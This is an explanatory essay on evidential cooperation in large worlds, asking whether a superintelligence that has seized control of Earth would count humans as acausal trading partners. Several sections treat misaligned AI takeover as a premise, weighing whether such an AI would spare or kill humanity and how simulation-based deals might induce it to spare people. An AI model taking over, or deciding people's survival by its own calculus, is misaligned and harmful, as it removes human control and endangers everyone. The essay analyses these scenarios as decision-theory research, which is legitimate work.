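# Whether humans qualify as partners in evidential cooperation in large worlds

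## What evidential cooperation in large worlds proposes

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is a proposal in decision theory, the study of how agents ought to choose. It concerns agents who live in a very large universe and care about what happens in all of it. According to ECL, such an agent's own values give it reason to help strangers it will never meet. Far beyond its reach, there are probably others who reason much as it does but want different things. If the agent spends some of its resources on their goals, its decision is evidence that they decide likewise, and so that some of them are spending resources on its goals. The agents don't communicate and can't check whether the others cooperated. Oesterheld (2017) first developed the idea at length in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, and presented it to altruists as a consideration that could change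 how they do the most good.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

The argument starts from a game. In the version in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Nguyen and Aldred, 2024), a player and an exact copy of her each have two buttons. "Defect" pays $1 to the one who presses it. "Cooperate" pays $2 to the other and nothing to the one who presses it. Neither sees the other's choice before making her own, they will never meet again, and each cares only about her own money. The table gives the player's payoff first and the copy's second.

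| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | $2, $2 | $0, $3 |
| **Player defects** | $3, $0 | $1, $1 |

The player gets $1 more by defecting, whatever the copy does. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an act should be chosen only for its causal effects. The player's choice has no effect on the copy's choice, so a player who follows CDT defects. The copy reasons the same way, and each gets $1.

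Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about outcomes. Two identical deterministic reasoners who face the same problem make the same choice, so one never cooperates while the other defects. If the player learned that she cooperates, she could infer that she gets $2, and if she learned that she defects, she could infer that she gets $1, so a follower of EDT cooperates.

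Functional decision theory reaches the same answer. The player treats her choice as determining the output of a procedure that she and the copy both run, so the link between them is logical. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning its own position, so it still cooperates in some cases where new information would lead an ordinary follower of EDT not to.

### From a copy to a stranger

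Exact copies are rare, so the interesting cases involve players who are less alike. Nguyen and Aldred list possible counterparts in order of decreasing similarity to the player: a copy with different-coloured shoes, a copy made a year ago who has lived somewhere else since, an identical twin, a randomly chosen human, a random alien, and a random intelligent being of any kind, including AIs. Shoe colour doesn't affect how anyone reasons about the game, but the differences further down the list do, so the player's choice gives her less and less evidence about the other's.

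The shrinking quantity is the correlation, *c*, which measures how much an agent's own choice to cooperate raises the probability it assigns to the other agent making the corresponding choice. For an exact copy *c* is 1, and for someone whose decision has nothing to do with the player's it is 0. In the game above, cooperating costs the player a sure $1 and raises her chance of receiving $2 by *c*, so it pays when *c* is above one half. The copy with the odd shoes is well above that threshold, but a random human very likely falls short of it.

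Correlation also depends on what the player already knows. Oesterheld adapts a game from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter in which twenty people who think alike each choose by letter whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating gives $2 to each of the nineteen others, and defecting gives the sender $5. Each player receives $38 if everyone cooperates and $5 if everyone defects. Suppose a postal worker whose forecasts are almost always right tells one player, before she mails her letter, that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. Her own choice no longer changes her estimate of theirs, so if she follows EDT, she takes the $5. Everyone else who hears such a forecast does the same, which is why the forecast comes true. Followers of EDT therefore do better in this game without the forecast, because a player's choice is good evidence about the others' choices only when she lacks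 better evidence. An updateless player would have committed in advance to cooperating whatever the postal worker told her, so she still cooperates.

### Adding a very large universe

With one partner, cooperation needed a correlation above 0.5. With nineteen partners and the stakes of the letter game, it is worthwhile once 38*c* exceeds 5, which requires a correlation of about 0.13. With a million partners at the same stakes, the threshold falls to 2.5 in a million. The argument relies on a large universe because it supplies enough partners for very weak correlations to matter. Oesterheld's illustration supposes that 99.99% of agents don't correlate with us at all, that the rest number a billion, and that our cooperating makes each of these 1% more likely to cooperate. We should then expect ten million more cooperators. He denies that this is a bet on a tiny chance of a huge gain, since with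 a billion roughly independent small chances, a large increase in cooperation is nearly certain. That is a fair reply if the 1% figure is right, but an error in the theory behind it would affect all billion partners at once.

Nguyen and Aldred give three physical reasons to think there are so many agents, each sufficient on its own. Space may go on forever, in which case it presumably contains infinitely many civilizations. Eternal inflation, a popular account of the early universe, implies that our universe is one bubble among many. And on the Everett (or "many-worlds") interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe keeps splitting into branches, many of them with agents much like us. Tentative polls that Oesterheld cites put support for this interpretation among physicists anywhere between 10% and 50%. The nearest branches offer little to trade, because people there mostly share our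 values already. A large but finite universe might not contain enough agents, since estimates of how rare intelligent life is differ enormously.

Someone who is unsure about all this still has a reason to give more weight to the possibility that the universe is large, because her decision matters far more if many others correlate with it. Oesterheld points out that the reasoning reverses for someone who cares about *average* welfare, since her influence is greatest in a small world. If the universe is infinite, the total amount of value may be infinite whatever anyone does, and then it's unclear how any act could be better than another. Gloor (2017), in *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, admits that this may be a strong objection. He replies that it applies to every ethics that adds up value across individuals, so it doesn't threaten ECL in particular, but this doesn't solve the problem.

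### Putting the two together

In Oesterheld's main example, one agent cares only about reducing suffering but lives where little suffering is left. She can do one more unit of good for her own cause, or a hundred units for agents elsewhere who also value art, science and happy societies. Another agent, in a different part of the universe, cares about art and interesting things. Her world is full of them, but also full of misery that she could easily relieve. Each could do far more for the other's values than for her own, but they can't sign a contract, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. If they also reason alike, each one's decision is evidence about the other's, and the case for cooperating with a copy applies to them too. The resulting policy is to help other agents' values wherever those values gain much more than one's own lose. Taken to its limit, this policy becomes a shared compromise,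 which *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) describes as everyone maximising the same weighted sum of utility functions.

Nguyen and Aldred use a three-agent game to show how this cooperation can work when distant agents face different choices and the agent one helps may be unable to help back. Agent A can keep $1 or, by clapping her hands, give B $4. B can keep $1 or, by whirring her antenna, give C $5. C can keep $2 or, by stamping her wheel, give A $7. No two of them can trade. But A can describe her choice as one between giving and keeping, and C's choice fits the same description. Clapping and stamping are then *analogous actions*, meaning that they play the same role in different situations. If A and C think alike, A's giving is evidence that C gives, and A should prefer getting $7 from C to keeping $1.

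So a partner need not be able to repay whoever helps it, which matters a good deal when one party is much weaker than the other. The example is a favorable case, though, because Nguyen and Aldred suggest picturing the three as copies of one language model with nearly identical prompts, and such copies can be expected to arrive at the same redescription. It's much less obvious that a human and an alien would.

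There is a further complication. An agent's decision correlates with those of agents who share its values too, and if they follow it into cooperating, they stop working full-time for the values they have in common. Nguyen and Aldred put numbers on this. Take a million agents, 10,000 of whom share one agent's values, while the other 990,000 want things it is indifferent to. Each can produce $1 worth of what it values, or $3 worth spread evenly over everybody's values. The agent's choice raises the probability of the same choice by 0.002 for each agent with its values and by 0.001 for each of the others. Its values then gain as follows:

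| Where the gain comes from | Agent defects | Agent cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Its own act | $1.00 | $0.03 |
| Agents who share its values | $20.00 | $0.60 |
| Agents with other values | $0 | $29.70 |
| **Total** | **about $21** | **about $30** |

Cooperation wins, and nearly all of the gain comes from agents with other values. If both correlations fall by half, it still wins, by about $15 to $11. In a large population, the result depends on the *relative correlation*, *r*, which is an agent's correlation with those who hold different values divided by its correlation with those who share its own. Here *r* is 0.5. If nothing else in the example changes, cooperation stops being the better choice when *r* drops below roughly 0.34. Nguyen and Aldred call the true value of *r* highly contested. Nguyen thinks it is high enough, but the explainer takes no position.

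### What has to be true

ECL can change what an agent does only if there are very many agents with different values and the agent's decisions correlate with some of theirs. There must also be gains from trade, which means that agents can benefit each other more than they could benefit themselves with the same resources, and that they know enough about each other's values to do so. Finally, the agents on both sides need *universe-wide values*, meaning that they care about what happens beyond the region they can causally affect.

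Partners must also care about something we can affect. Oesterheld imagines the Namuhs, brilliant decision theorists in another part of the multiverse who care only about Namuhs and whose bodies could not exist under our physics. Even if their reasoning matched ours perfectly, we could do nothing for them. Nor could we do anything for distant people who care only about their own family or planet. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of the explainer, *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs*, Nguyen agreed with a reader that ECL has less to offer anyone who cares little about distant events.

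The correlation condition is also narrower than it sounds. Oesterheld stresses that if an agent does something only for a certain reason, its action gives it no evidence about agents who don't know or care about that reason. So an agent that cooperates because of ECL gets evidence about others who take this sort of reasoning seriously, but almost none about people who would dismiss it.

### Where the idea comes from

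Philosophers had discussed cooperation between similar reasoners since the 1970s. Hofstadter named it *superrationality* in 1983, in a *Scientific American* article that also reported that most of his friends defected when he had them play a prisoner's dilemma. After a conversation with Lukas Gloor, Oesterheld applied superrationality to a large universe. He thinks it rarely matters on Earth, because there are few agents and ordinary reciprocity already accounts for most cooperation.

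He called the result multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR), the name used in older texts. ECL requires only that agents be similar, whereas in *acausal trade* they predict each other in detail, for instance by reading each other's source code.

Treutlein's report, drafted in 2018 and revised in 2023, recast the idea as a bargaining problem among agents who are uncertain about each other's values. Lukas Finnveden wrote a series of posts in 2023, and the titles listed in the *Overview* from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), the research group that hosted much of this work, include *Can we benefit the values of distant AIs?* and *Are our choices analogous to AIs' choices?* Nguyen and Aldred's explainer followed in 2024. DiGiovanni (2025) expressed scepticism in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, on the ground that agents plausibly correlate much more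 with those who share their values than with those who don't. CLR states that ECL is not currently one of its research priorities.

### The causal decision theorist's objection

The main reason to reject the idea is causal decision theory. A causal decision theorist can accept that her cooperating would be evidence that distant agents cooperate too, but deny that this gives her a reason to cooperate, because her choice doesn't affect what they do.

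Many philosophers hold this position. The usual test is Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing a small, certain prize. A reliable predictor has put a large prize in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. In a survey of professional philosophers published in 2014, which Oesterheld cites, about 30% would take both boxes, as CDT recommends, and about 20% would take only the closed one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both.

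Causalists also have cases in which following the evidence looks foolish. In one that Oesterheld borrows from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a gene causes both deadly throat abscesses and a liking for chewing gum. Among carriers, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die. Among non-carriers, the figures are 8% and 11%. Gum protects both groups, yet chewers as a whole die far more often than non-chewers because most of them carry the gene. Giving up gum would seem to be evidence that one lacks the gene, but it would be a mistake. If EDT recommends giving it up, that is a reason to doubt its recommendations about aliens too.

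Oesterheld has two answers. The first is that a gene acts on the chooser from outside in the gum case, whereas two similar reasoners are linked through the reasoning itself. Some decision theories treat these cases differently, and recommend both chewing gum and cooperating with copies. Second, he doubts that EDT goes wrong about gum at all. A person who decides after studying the mortality figures learns little about her genes from her decision, because the figures explain it rather than a craving. I think evidentialists most need the second kind of answer, since the first protects superrationality by giving up plain EDT.

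Proponents also argue against CDT. In his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Arif Ahmed describes a player choosing between two bets on the claim that the past was such as to cause the player to take the second bet. The first bet wins $10 if the claim is true and loses $1 if it is false. The second wins $1 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Whether or not the claim is true, the first bet leaves the player $9 better off than the second, and nobody can influence the past, so Ahmed argues that CDT recommends the first bet. But taking the first bet shows that the claim was false, so anyone who takes it loses $1, while anyone who takes the second wins $1. Some philosophers question whether this is a genuine decision.

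Oesterheld concedes that no experiment will settle the dispute. If a player cooperates with her copy and collects $2, the causalist will say that the copy was going to cooperate anyway and that she could have had $3 by defecting.

He does think that causalists can support a weaker form of ECL, one that leaves out agents who already exist elsewhere. A follower of CDT who expects someone to copy her tonight has a causal reason to commit herself now to cooperating, since her commitment will shape what every copy does tomorrow. If the Everett interpretation is right, near-copies of her come into being all the time. He also mentions the argument that a person who gives EDT some credence should let it dominate her decisions in a large enough universe, because much more is at stake if EDT is true. That argument needs a common scale for the stakes under rival theories, and a causalist can refuse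 to supply one.

To predict what a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all tasks, would do, it matters less which decision theory is correct than which one the AI follows. If it reasons causally, ECL gives it no reason to do anything for agents already living elsewhere. If it instead finds the evidential argument convincing, has universe-wide values that differ from human ones, and sees gains to be had from trade, it would look for agents who want other things and whose decisions correlate with its own. Humans want other things, and the AI may have learned to reason somewhat like them, since its abilities would have come largely from learning to predict what they write. But the universe presumably also contains other superintelligences, whose reasoning may resemble the AI's far more closely than any person's does. It is therefore unclear whether a superintelligence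 trained on human data would count humans among its partners.

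## Whose decisions and whose values are being weighed

Whether a superintelligence would count humans among its partners depends on which humans we mean. Suppose an AI with values of its own has taken control of Earth. The *local humans* are the people alive near it. The *distant counterparts* are people much like us who live on planets it will never reach and have not yet built advanced AI. There may also be *successful civilizations*, which control large resources and have built superintelligences that share their values. All three groups may want similar things, but they differ in what they can offer the AI and in how its decision could be evidence about their decisions.

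Local humans have the weakest claim to being partners. Finnveden, in *Implications of ECL*, attributes almost all the benefits of ECL to evidence about very distant actors. An AI that has taken over can observe the people around it, so its own decision gives it little further evidence about their choices. They also have little left to offer it. Their most important decision was what kind of AI to build, and the AI has already seen the result. An updateless AI could still take that decision into account, but most other reasoners would not.

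The AI can't observe its makers' distant counterparts, but these counterparts still have something to offer it. They are about to build AIs, and could try to ensure that any AI that escapes their control at least has values that distant AIs would approve of. Finnveden considers this but finds it very hard to tell which changes would help. He also thinks people's decisions are less likely to be evidence about misaligned AIs than about evolved aliens, since the AIs' minds and circumstances probably differ more from ours.

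Civilizations that build aligned AI can give other AIs a reason to help human values, even if no human decision correlates with any AI's. Finnveden doesn't treat aligned AIs as a separate category, because they have the same values as the species that made them. Oesterheld suggests that two AIs explicitly based on the same decision theory may correlate more than two humans who aren't copies. Suppose, then, that people with values like ours have built a superintelligence that pursues those values. When the AI on Earth decides whether to spend something on values other than its own, its choice is evidence about how the aligned superintelligence decides the same question. If the superintelligence does spend on others' values, some of its resources go toward the goals of Earth's AI. Earth's AI therefore has a reason to help human values.

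Such civilizations also make better partners than people today. Finnveden expects future actors to know far more about which value systems exist, and to face immediate decisions about what to do with their part of the universe. But the argument works only if enough of these civilizations exist with values like ours, though they needn't be biologically human. It is also weaker if aligned AIs leave questions like this to their makers, because the AIs' choices would then be partly human ones, and the correlation between people and AIs would matter again.

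### Helping one agent and being helped by another

The AI may help one civilization and be helped by another. In Nguyen and Aldred's game with clapping, whirring and stamping, A can help only B, B can help only C, and C can help only A. The last column below shows how strongly each agent must correlate with the one who can help her before giving is worthwhile.

| Agent | Gives up | Could receive | Correlation needed |
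|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | $7 from C | 0.14 with C |
| B | $1 | $4 from A | 0.25 with A |
| C | $2 | $5 from B | 0.40 with B |

A's correlation with B, the agent she helps, doesn't enter her calculation directly. Suppose C is 80% likely to do whatever A does, which makes their correlation 0.6. If A gives, she can expect 0.8 × $7, or $5.60. If she keeps her dollar, she can expect that dollar plus 0.2 × $7, or $2.40. She should give, although B will never do anything for her. But the arrangement still depends on everyone in it. If C's correlation with B were below 0.4, C would keep her $2, and once A realised this, she would have no reason to give.

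In section 2.9 of his paper, on whom to treat beneficially, Oesterheld extends the idea to a ring of six players, each of whom can either keep $2 or give the next player $5. If they play repeatedly, ordinary reciprocity can sustain giving, but the effect of a gift has to pass through the five other players before it returns to the giver, and one uncooperative player can stop it. Superrational cooperation depends only on the correlation between each player and the one before her, so adding players doesn't weaken it. An AI could therefore have a reason to help human values even if nobody who holds them can benefit it, provided its decision correlates with those of agents who can. Further difficulties arise when stronger and weaker agents form a chain and know their positions in it.

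Oesterheld allows one exclusion. A cooperator can safely refuse to help agents who don't cooperate superrationally at all, because that rule excludes neither her nor any other cooperator. A stricter rule, such as helping only those able to repay, is riskier, because if she looks for rules that favor her at other cooperators' expense, she should expect others to look for rules that exclude her.

This matters for local humans, since most people alive today have never heard of ECL and an AI could leave them out under the permitted rule. They might still benefit through someone else. Suppose B keeps her money whatever anyone else does, but a fourth agent, D, cooperates and wants B to be well off. Giving money to B is then a way of helping D. Local humans who don't take part in ECL are in B's position, and whether the AI has any reason to be kind to them depends on whether some cooperating agent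 wants them to be well off.

### Which human values count

ECL can give weight to only some of what people value. Finnveden counts a person's values as universe-wide if, assuming her actions influence an enormous number of distant worlds, the effects there would make up most of what she cares about when choosing between actions. Caring a little about distant places is not enough. Few people would pass this test with everything they value. But someone who is morally uncertain, or who cares about several things, may have one set of concerns that passes, and ECL can apply to those alone. Finnveden thinks this is probably the more realistic picture of most humans.

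Self-interest and attachment to one's own family, town or planet fail the test because distant agents can't further them. In the comments on *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs*, Nguyen said that people with such values might still have some reason to care about ECL, for instance because of possible cooperation with a future AI on Earth. Nguyen guessed that this shouldn't influence them much, but hadn't worked through the case.

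Oesterheld concludes from people's behaviour that most are altruistic to some extent but care more about near events than distant ones. Most people in rich countries would save a child from drowning in a nearby pond, yet they give relatively little to charity and prefer local causes when they do give. People can also want different things for distant places than for their own surroundings. For example, many who favour legalising cannabis would be uncomfortable if their spouse began smoking it regularly. An agent in a distant society can act only on these people's views about how distant societies should be. Likewise, Earth's AI would need to know how a successful civilisation wants regions like ours to be used.

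The values must also concern states of the world. Distant agents can't help a person keep a rule against killing that applies only to her own conduct, but they can act on a wish for fewer murders anywhere. In the 2014 survey of philosophers, 23.6% called themselves consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, and 44.1% favored ethical views centered on duties or character. Oesterheld expects that most people who hold duty- or character-based views also care about results to some degree. The values don't have to be moral. A wish that distant civilizations be fascinating counts as much as a wish that they be happy, provided it guides what the person does.

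Widely shared values have an advantage. Finnveden measures an agent's influence when acting on a value by multiplying the number of actors who share the value, adjusted for their power, by the agent's average correlation with them. Suppose that ten times as many actors share someone's conception of suffering as share her conception of a good future, but that they correlate with her half as strongly on average. The value to her of working against suffering, relative to working towards that future, then rises fivefold. Human hopes for the future may include many details specific to our species, whereas very many evolved beings may object to suffering. An AI adding up its partners' values would presumably find the same pattern, so it might give the most weight to the human values that are least specific to humans.

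### Influence and survival

If human values get weight, the people who hold them might gain influence, in that an AI somewhere would use resources to promote those values. Whether the people near that AI survive and live tolerably is a separate question. For example, a successful civilization might want as much happiness as possible, wherever it occurs. If Earth's AI set aside resources for that civilization's values, it would use them to produce as much happiness as it could, and leaving eight billion people on a planet is unlikely to be the best way to do that.

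An AI trained on human writing is well placed to provide influence of this kind because it would know human values much better than most aliens' values. Oesterheld counts such unequal knowledge of value systems among the sources of gains from specialisation. The AI probably wouldn't need to keep people around for this purpose. Finnveden notes that humans can conveniently advance one another's universe-wide values by supporting whoever holds them and listening to their advice, but a superintelligence could probably do without the advice.

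According to Finnveden, ECL would protect local humans only if some distant actors have universe-wide values that specifically favor preserving civilizations that have not yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI) over other uses of the same resources. An AI that took those actors into account might give humanity a utopia the size of a solar system instead of killing everyone. The actors could be aliens who dislike the destruction of young civilizations. So giving weight to human values is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary to protect local humans.

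The best reason for hope is that preservation takes few resources. The Milky Way alone has at least a hundred billion stars, and if many civilizations care even slightly about the survival of others like them, an AI could satisfy that concern by giving up one star. But a civilization that values outcomes in proportion to the resources spent on them will want to use that star for something it values more.

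Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, describes a deal that brings out this conflict. If humanity succeeds in aligning a superintelligence, he wants it to run many simulations of societies about to build AGI, realistic enough to fool a young AI. If an AI takes over in a simulation and commits to leaving its humans in peace for at least a billion years, it gets ten planets in the real universe. If it harms them, it can expect at best a server to run on. An AI in the real world couldn't rule out that it was in such a simulation. By sparing its humans, it would lose one planet if it was in the real world and gain ten if it was simulated. An AI that valued each planet equally should therefore spare them if it thought the chance of being in one of these simulations was above one in eleven.

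The deal differs from plain ECL because the simulators watch what the AI does and reward it accordingly, but it needs the same kind of benefactor, one who would rather save humans than use the planets for something else. Matolcsi concedes that it is a bad deal for total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of welfare, because the successful civilization hands over more planets than it saves. He would make the deal anyway because he doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed. Concern for particular people would normally play no role in ECL, but Matolcsi extends his to people in other worlds where alignment failed, which gives distant agents something they can act on. He also treats survival as a matter of degree, offering ten planets for leaving humans alone, fewer in proportion to how many die in the takeover, and still two if only some population remains alive and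 free.

Matolcsi quotes several objections from Nate Soares, another writer on AI risk. Soares guesses that one big universe is more than twice as much fun as two small ones, so a successful civilization would rather keep its planets. He also suspects that success may be extremely rare among worlds that began like ours. If our success would take as much luck as winning 75 coin tosses in a row, the winners would struggle to buy the losers a single star even with everything they had. Matolcsi replies to the first point that many people already think saving Earth is worth a few extra planets elsewhere, and that even a small number of them could give up planets from their own share. This describes current opinion fairly, but the people who would have to give up the planets belong to a civilization that has had a very long time to change its mind. Matolcsi mainly hopes that some diversity of views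 will last among them.

### Mistakes about whose values count

An AI can give weight to human values without sparing humans, and overlooking this is the most serious mistake. Nearly all humans value their own survival, but a person's wish to go on living is self-interest, and distant agents had no way to trade with it. The values that earned weight belong to successful civilizations, and anyone who relies on them to argue that humans will be spared has to show that they include a preference for keeping other civilizations' people alive.

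Even if humans decide too differently from superintelligences to be their partners, human values may still benefit, because aligned superintelligences may represent them. An estimate that lists successful civilizations and their aligned AIs as separate parties, however, counts the same values twice. Treating all eight billion people on Earth as partners also inflates the estimate, because hardly any of them cooperate for the reasons ECL requires.

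Wishful thinking is harder to correct. Oesterheld warns against interpreting what others would want on reflection so that it matches one's own views. He imagines environmentalists deciding that he would love wild nature if he spent more time contemplating it, and then acting on his behalf. People who hope to survive an AI takeover are similarly tempted to assume that any wise and powerful civilization would want to save them.

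## How far an AI trained on human data would decide as humans do

Successful civilizations and their aligned AIs might bring human values some weight, but people are partners in their own right only if the AI's decision is evidence about theirs. The number to estimate is the correlation *c*, seen from the AI's side:

*c* = P(distant humans cooperate | the AI cooperates) − P(distant humans cooperate | the AI does not)

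"Cooperate" here means spending resources on other agents' values because of the kind of argument ECL makes. Both probabilities are the AI's own. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* uses the same difference and calculates it from the deciding agent's prior, the probabilities it starts out with. Suppose the AI would put the chance that a typical distant human cooperates at 12% if it learned that it cooperates itself, and at 10% if it learned that it doesn't. Then *c* is 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02. People who would cooperate whatever the AI does add nothing to *c*, however many there are.

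In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden offers an easier way to picture the correlation. With probability *c*, the other party takes the action that corresponds to the agent's own, and otherwise it behaves independently. If it cooperates with probability *p* when behaving independently, its overall probability of cooperating is *c* + (1 − *c*)*p* when the agent cooperates and (1 − *c*)*p* when the agent doesn't. The difference is *c*, so a correlation of 0.02 is like a 1 in 50 chance that the human and the AI are running the same procedure for this one decision.

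### The likeness has to concern this decision

A language model can share a person's vocabulary, general knowledge and sense of humour, but these bear on *c* only if they affect the decision. Writers on ECL say that an agent has *acausal influence* over another when its choice is evidence about the other's. The amount of influence depends on the particular decision, not on how alike the two are in general. Two strangers who work through the argument for ECL in the same way may tell us more about each other's choices than two sisters with the same upbringing, only one of whom has come across the argument. The agents don't need to be physically alike either. Two calculators with different circuits will agree on a long multiplication, so anyone who has seen one answer knows the other.

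Acausal trade would require people to predict a distant superintelligence they have never seen. They can hardly do this, so their only available link to it is similar reasoning.

The choices also have to match. The AI is deciding what to do with star systems, while a distant human is deciding where to donate or what sort of AI to build. Finnveden sets *c* to zero for any civilization that has no analogous action to take. But in *Asymmetric ECL*, he also counts thinking a certain thought or deciding by a certain method as an action, and he sketches a method that very different agents could share. The agent considers everyone else who is trying to decide and looks for a joint policy that recommends something to each of them. It must expect its own values to fare better if it follows the method than if it simply pursues them, and every other participant must expect the same for their own values.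 The policy should also divide the gains fairly and be one that others would naturally arrive at. The method isn't specific to star systems or donations, so a human and an AI who both follow it might be taking the same action.

Finnveden has doubts about his own proposal, because the participants would be making wild guesses about each other's beliefs, and about each other's beliefs about beliefs. He also asks whether an agent can treat its own rough, good-faith attempt at the method as evidence that others use much more advanced versions, or the reverse. The answer matters a great deal for humans and superintelligences, because a person can do little more than resolve to be considerate towards other values, while an AI might compute the policy in detail and improve the method as it goes. If these are really different acts, *c* is close to zero even if both started from the same thought.

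### Where a correlation could come from

Training on human text is the most obvious reason an AI might decide as humans do. The essay *Foom & Doom 2*, on why aligning AI is technically hard, argues that when a language model outputs something as part of a skilful plan, 99% of the explanation is that humans would output the same thing under similar circumstances. If that carries over to the AI's decision about ECL, human dispositions are among the causes of the decision. An AI that found itself cooperating could then infer that people like those who wrote its training text tend to cooperate when they think about such questions, and its makers' distant counterparts are people of that kind.

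This link resembles the gum-chewing gene, though, because human dispositions produce both the AI's habit and the behaviour of distant people, even if the AI and those people don't reason alike when they decide. Decision theories that count only links through reasoning would give an inherited habit no weight. Even under EDT, the habit may provide no further evidence when the AI chooses. If the AI can examine its own inclinations, it already knows that it picked up a cooperative habit from its training text, so it learns nothing more about the people who wrote that text by acting on the habit.

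The AI also learns decision theory from human authors, which is more relevant because it bears directly on the decision to cooperate. Its first knowledge of Newcomb's problem and of prisoner's dilemmas between copies comes from arguments that people invented. If it finds the arguments for evidential decision theory convincing, that is some evidence that people on other planets who meet similar arguments do too. But philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem, with more of them favoring the causal answer. The training text therefore contains both sides, and which one the AI takes may depend on details of its training that no distant human shares.

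Even without human training data, an AI might decide as humans do if there is a best way to reason about such choices, because capable reasoners may arrive at it wherever they come from. Finnveden considers a similar argument about whether people with different values make correlated decisions. The reasoning for ECL is almost the same whatever a person values, so her decision should be about as much evidence of what people with different values decide as of what people who share her values decide. He thinks similar considerations apply between humans and AIs.

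He also counters that most of what anyone knows about how people respond to ECL comes from seeing what they do. A person's own decision may mainly add evidence about agents who are especially like her and in especially similar situations, and sharing her values may be part of being like her. DiGiovanni thinks doubts about ECL apply to early AIs as well as to humans, and probably to advanced superintelligences.

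If AIs and humans decide alike because good reasoning converges, training on human data does not itself make their decisions more likely to correlate. An AI built by aliens would be just as likely to correlate with humans as one built on Earth, provided it reasoned equally well. The correlation would also depend on how well people reason, since someone who stops halfway through an argument may not reach the same conclusion as a superintelligence.

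### How likely Finnveden thinks it is

Finnveden asks whether people's choices are evidence about what misaligned AIs will do. He thinks this is less likely than a correlation with evolved aliens, because AIs probably have less similar minds and face less similar decisions. When he estimates how much more people should care about distant civilizations because of ECL, he first assumes no relevant correlation with misaligned AIs. He argues that including them would at most double the result, because he doesn't expect civilizations run by misaligned AIs to be much more numerous than those whose values come from evolved species, and he considers the case for cooperating with them weaker.

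Finnveden would also be surprised if ECL implied that people should give a random AI's values more than half the priority of their own, and equally surprised if it implied this for a random alien's values. He notes in a footnote that his estimate describes the current state of the arguments, and that on reflection he might find it as reasonable to cooperate with misaligned AIs as with evolved civilizations that have not yet built advanced AI.

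His two reasons don't apply equally to an AI trained on human text. He is thinking of misaligned AIs across the universe, most of which would have learned from another species' writing or from no writing at all. An AI from Earth should have a mind more like a human's than the average AI in that group. But training on human text does much less to make the decisions it faces like those a human faces. A person who thinks about ECL today has few resources by cosmic standards, knows almost nothing about distant values, and may never have to act on her conclusion. The AI would have enormous resources and would have to decide how to use them.

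However, Finnveden points out that if very few people in civilizations like ours follow EDT while many AIs do, a person who follows EDT might have more influence over the average AI than over the average person. But those AIs would doubt that they had much influence over people, since most people wouldn't be deciding on evidential grounds. The AI therefore can't simply adopt an estimate made from the human side.

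### How the AI could lose the correlation

The AI might reproduce what humans write by a different process from the one that made them write it, just as an actor can deliver a generous speech convincingly without becoming generous. A model that learns to predict text has to match what people say, but it need not weigh the considerations that led them to say it. The difference may not show while the AI stays close to its training text, but the two processes can lead to different decisions in situations far from anything in that text, such as allocating a galaxy, which no human has ever had to do. *Foom & Doom 2* contrasts the language model with a future AI that works more like a brain, whose output is explained 99% by an explicit plan that the AI wants to carry out. What that AI says depends less on what people would have said. Yet people make plans too, so an AI that copied human text less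 might share more of the process behind human decisions.

Further training and reflection could replace the ways of making decisions that an AI learned from human data. After a model learns to predict text, developers train it further, often by rewarding success at tasks, and a capable AI may later revise its own ways of reasoning. Oesterheld, in *Values and non-causal reasoning of superintelligent AIs*, expects many long-lasting civilizations to turn to AI because evolved minds are badly suited to frequent maintenance or improvement. Because an AI is easier to modify, its reasoning can also move further from its human starting point. If good reasoning converges, these changes might bring the AI closer to the few people who reason best about how to make decisions, but they would take it further from everyone else.

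An AI trained on human text may also already know what the people near it did, because it has read much of what humans have written before it starts deliberating. Followers of EDT can influence only what they haven't yet learned about, which is why Finnveden says that information can reduce their power. Unless it is updateless, an AI that has seen whether its makers cooperated can no longer influence them in this way. Finnveden suggests that it might be good to keep early AI systems from thinking about these topics until they and we are more competent.

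Such observation doesn't reveal what humans on distant planets chose, so the AI's decision can still be evidence about them, but what it knows about nearby people weakens that evidence. Suppose the AI regards itself as a member of the same population as humans and initially considers every rate of cooperation in that population, from 0 to 100%, equally likely. After it has seen *n* human decisions, cooperating rather than not cooperating raises its estimate of the probability that an unobserved human cooperates by *c* = 1/(*n* + 3). With no observations, *c* is one third. After 97 observations it is 0.01, and after 9,997 it is 0.0001. These assumptions favor a strong link, because they treat a superintelligence as just another human. On the other hand, few people have ever had to decide what to do about ECL, so the relevant *n* may be small. And if the AI and some distant people would follow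 exactly the same reasoning, its decision remains evidence about theirs however many other people's decisions it has seen.

A commenter on *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a post that answers common objections to ECL, says that learning a lot about a partner seems good for acausal trade but bad for ECL, and suspects that this is because the two cases involve learning different things. That seems right, since learning what someone chose removes influence over her choice, while learning how she reasons may raise or lower the estimated correlation without removing that influence.

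### A successor can inherit its parent's partners

Further training doesn't necessarily remove an AI's reason to cooperate with humans if the AI itself decides what it will become. Finnveden argues that when an agent that follows EDT designs its successor, it wants the successor to help the agents it was correlated with when it made the choice, regardless of which agents the successor is correlated with.

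In his example, Alice and Bob each choose a program to play a prisoner's dilemma for them, in which a player can pay $1 to send the other $10. One program always defects. The other is updateless, and its choices almost certainly match those of the same program on the other side. Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will deploy the updateless program, but she believes that her choice of program is no evidence about his choice or about what either program will do. If she deploys the updateless program, it will cooperate, because it calculates that cooperating costs $1 and brings an expected $5. But Alice believes her chance of getting Bob's $10 is the same whichever program she picks, so she deploys the one that defects and saves the $1.

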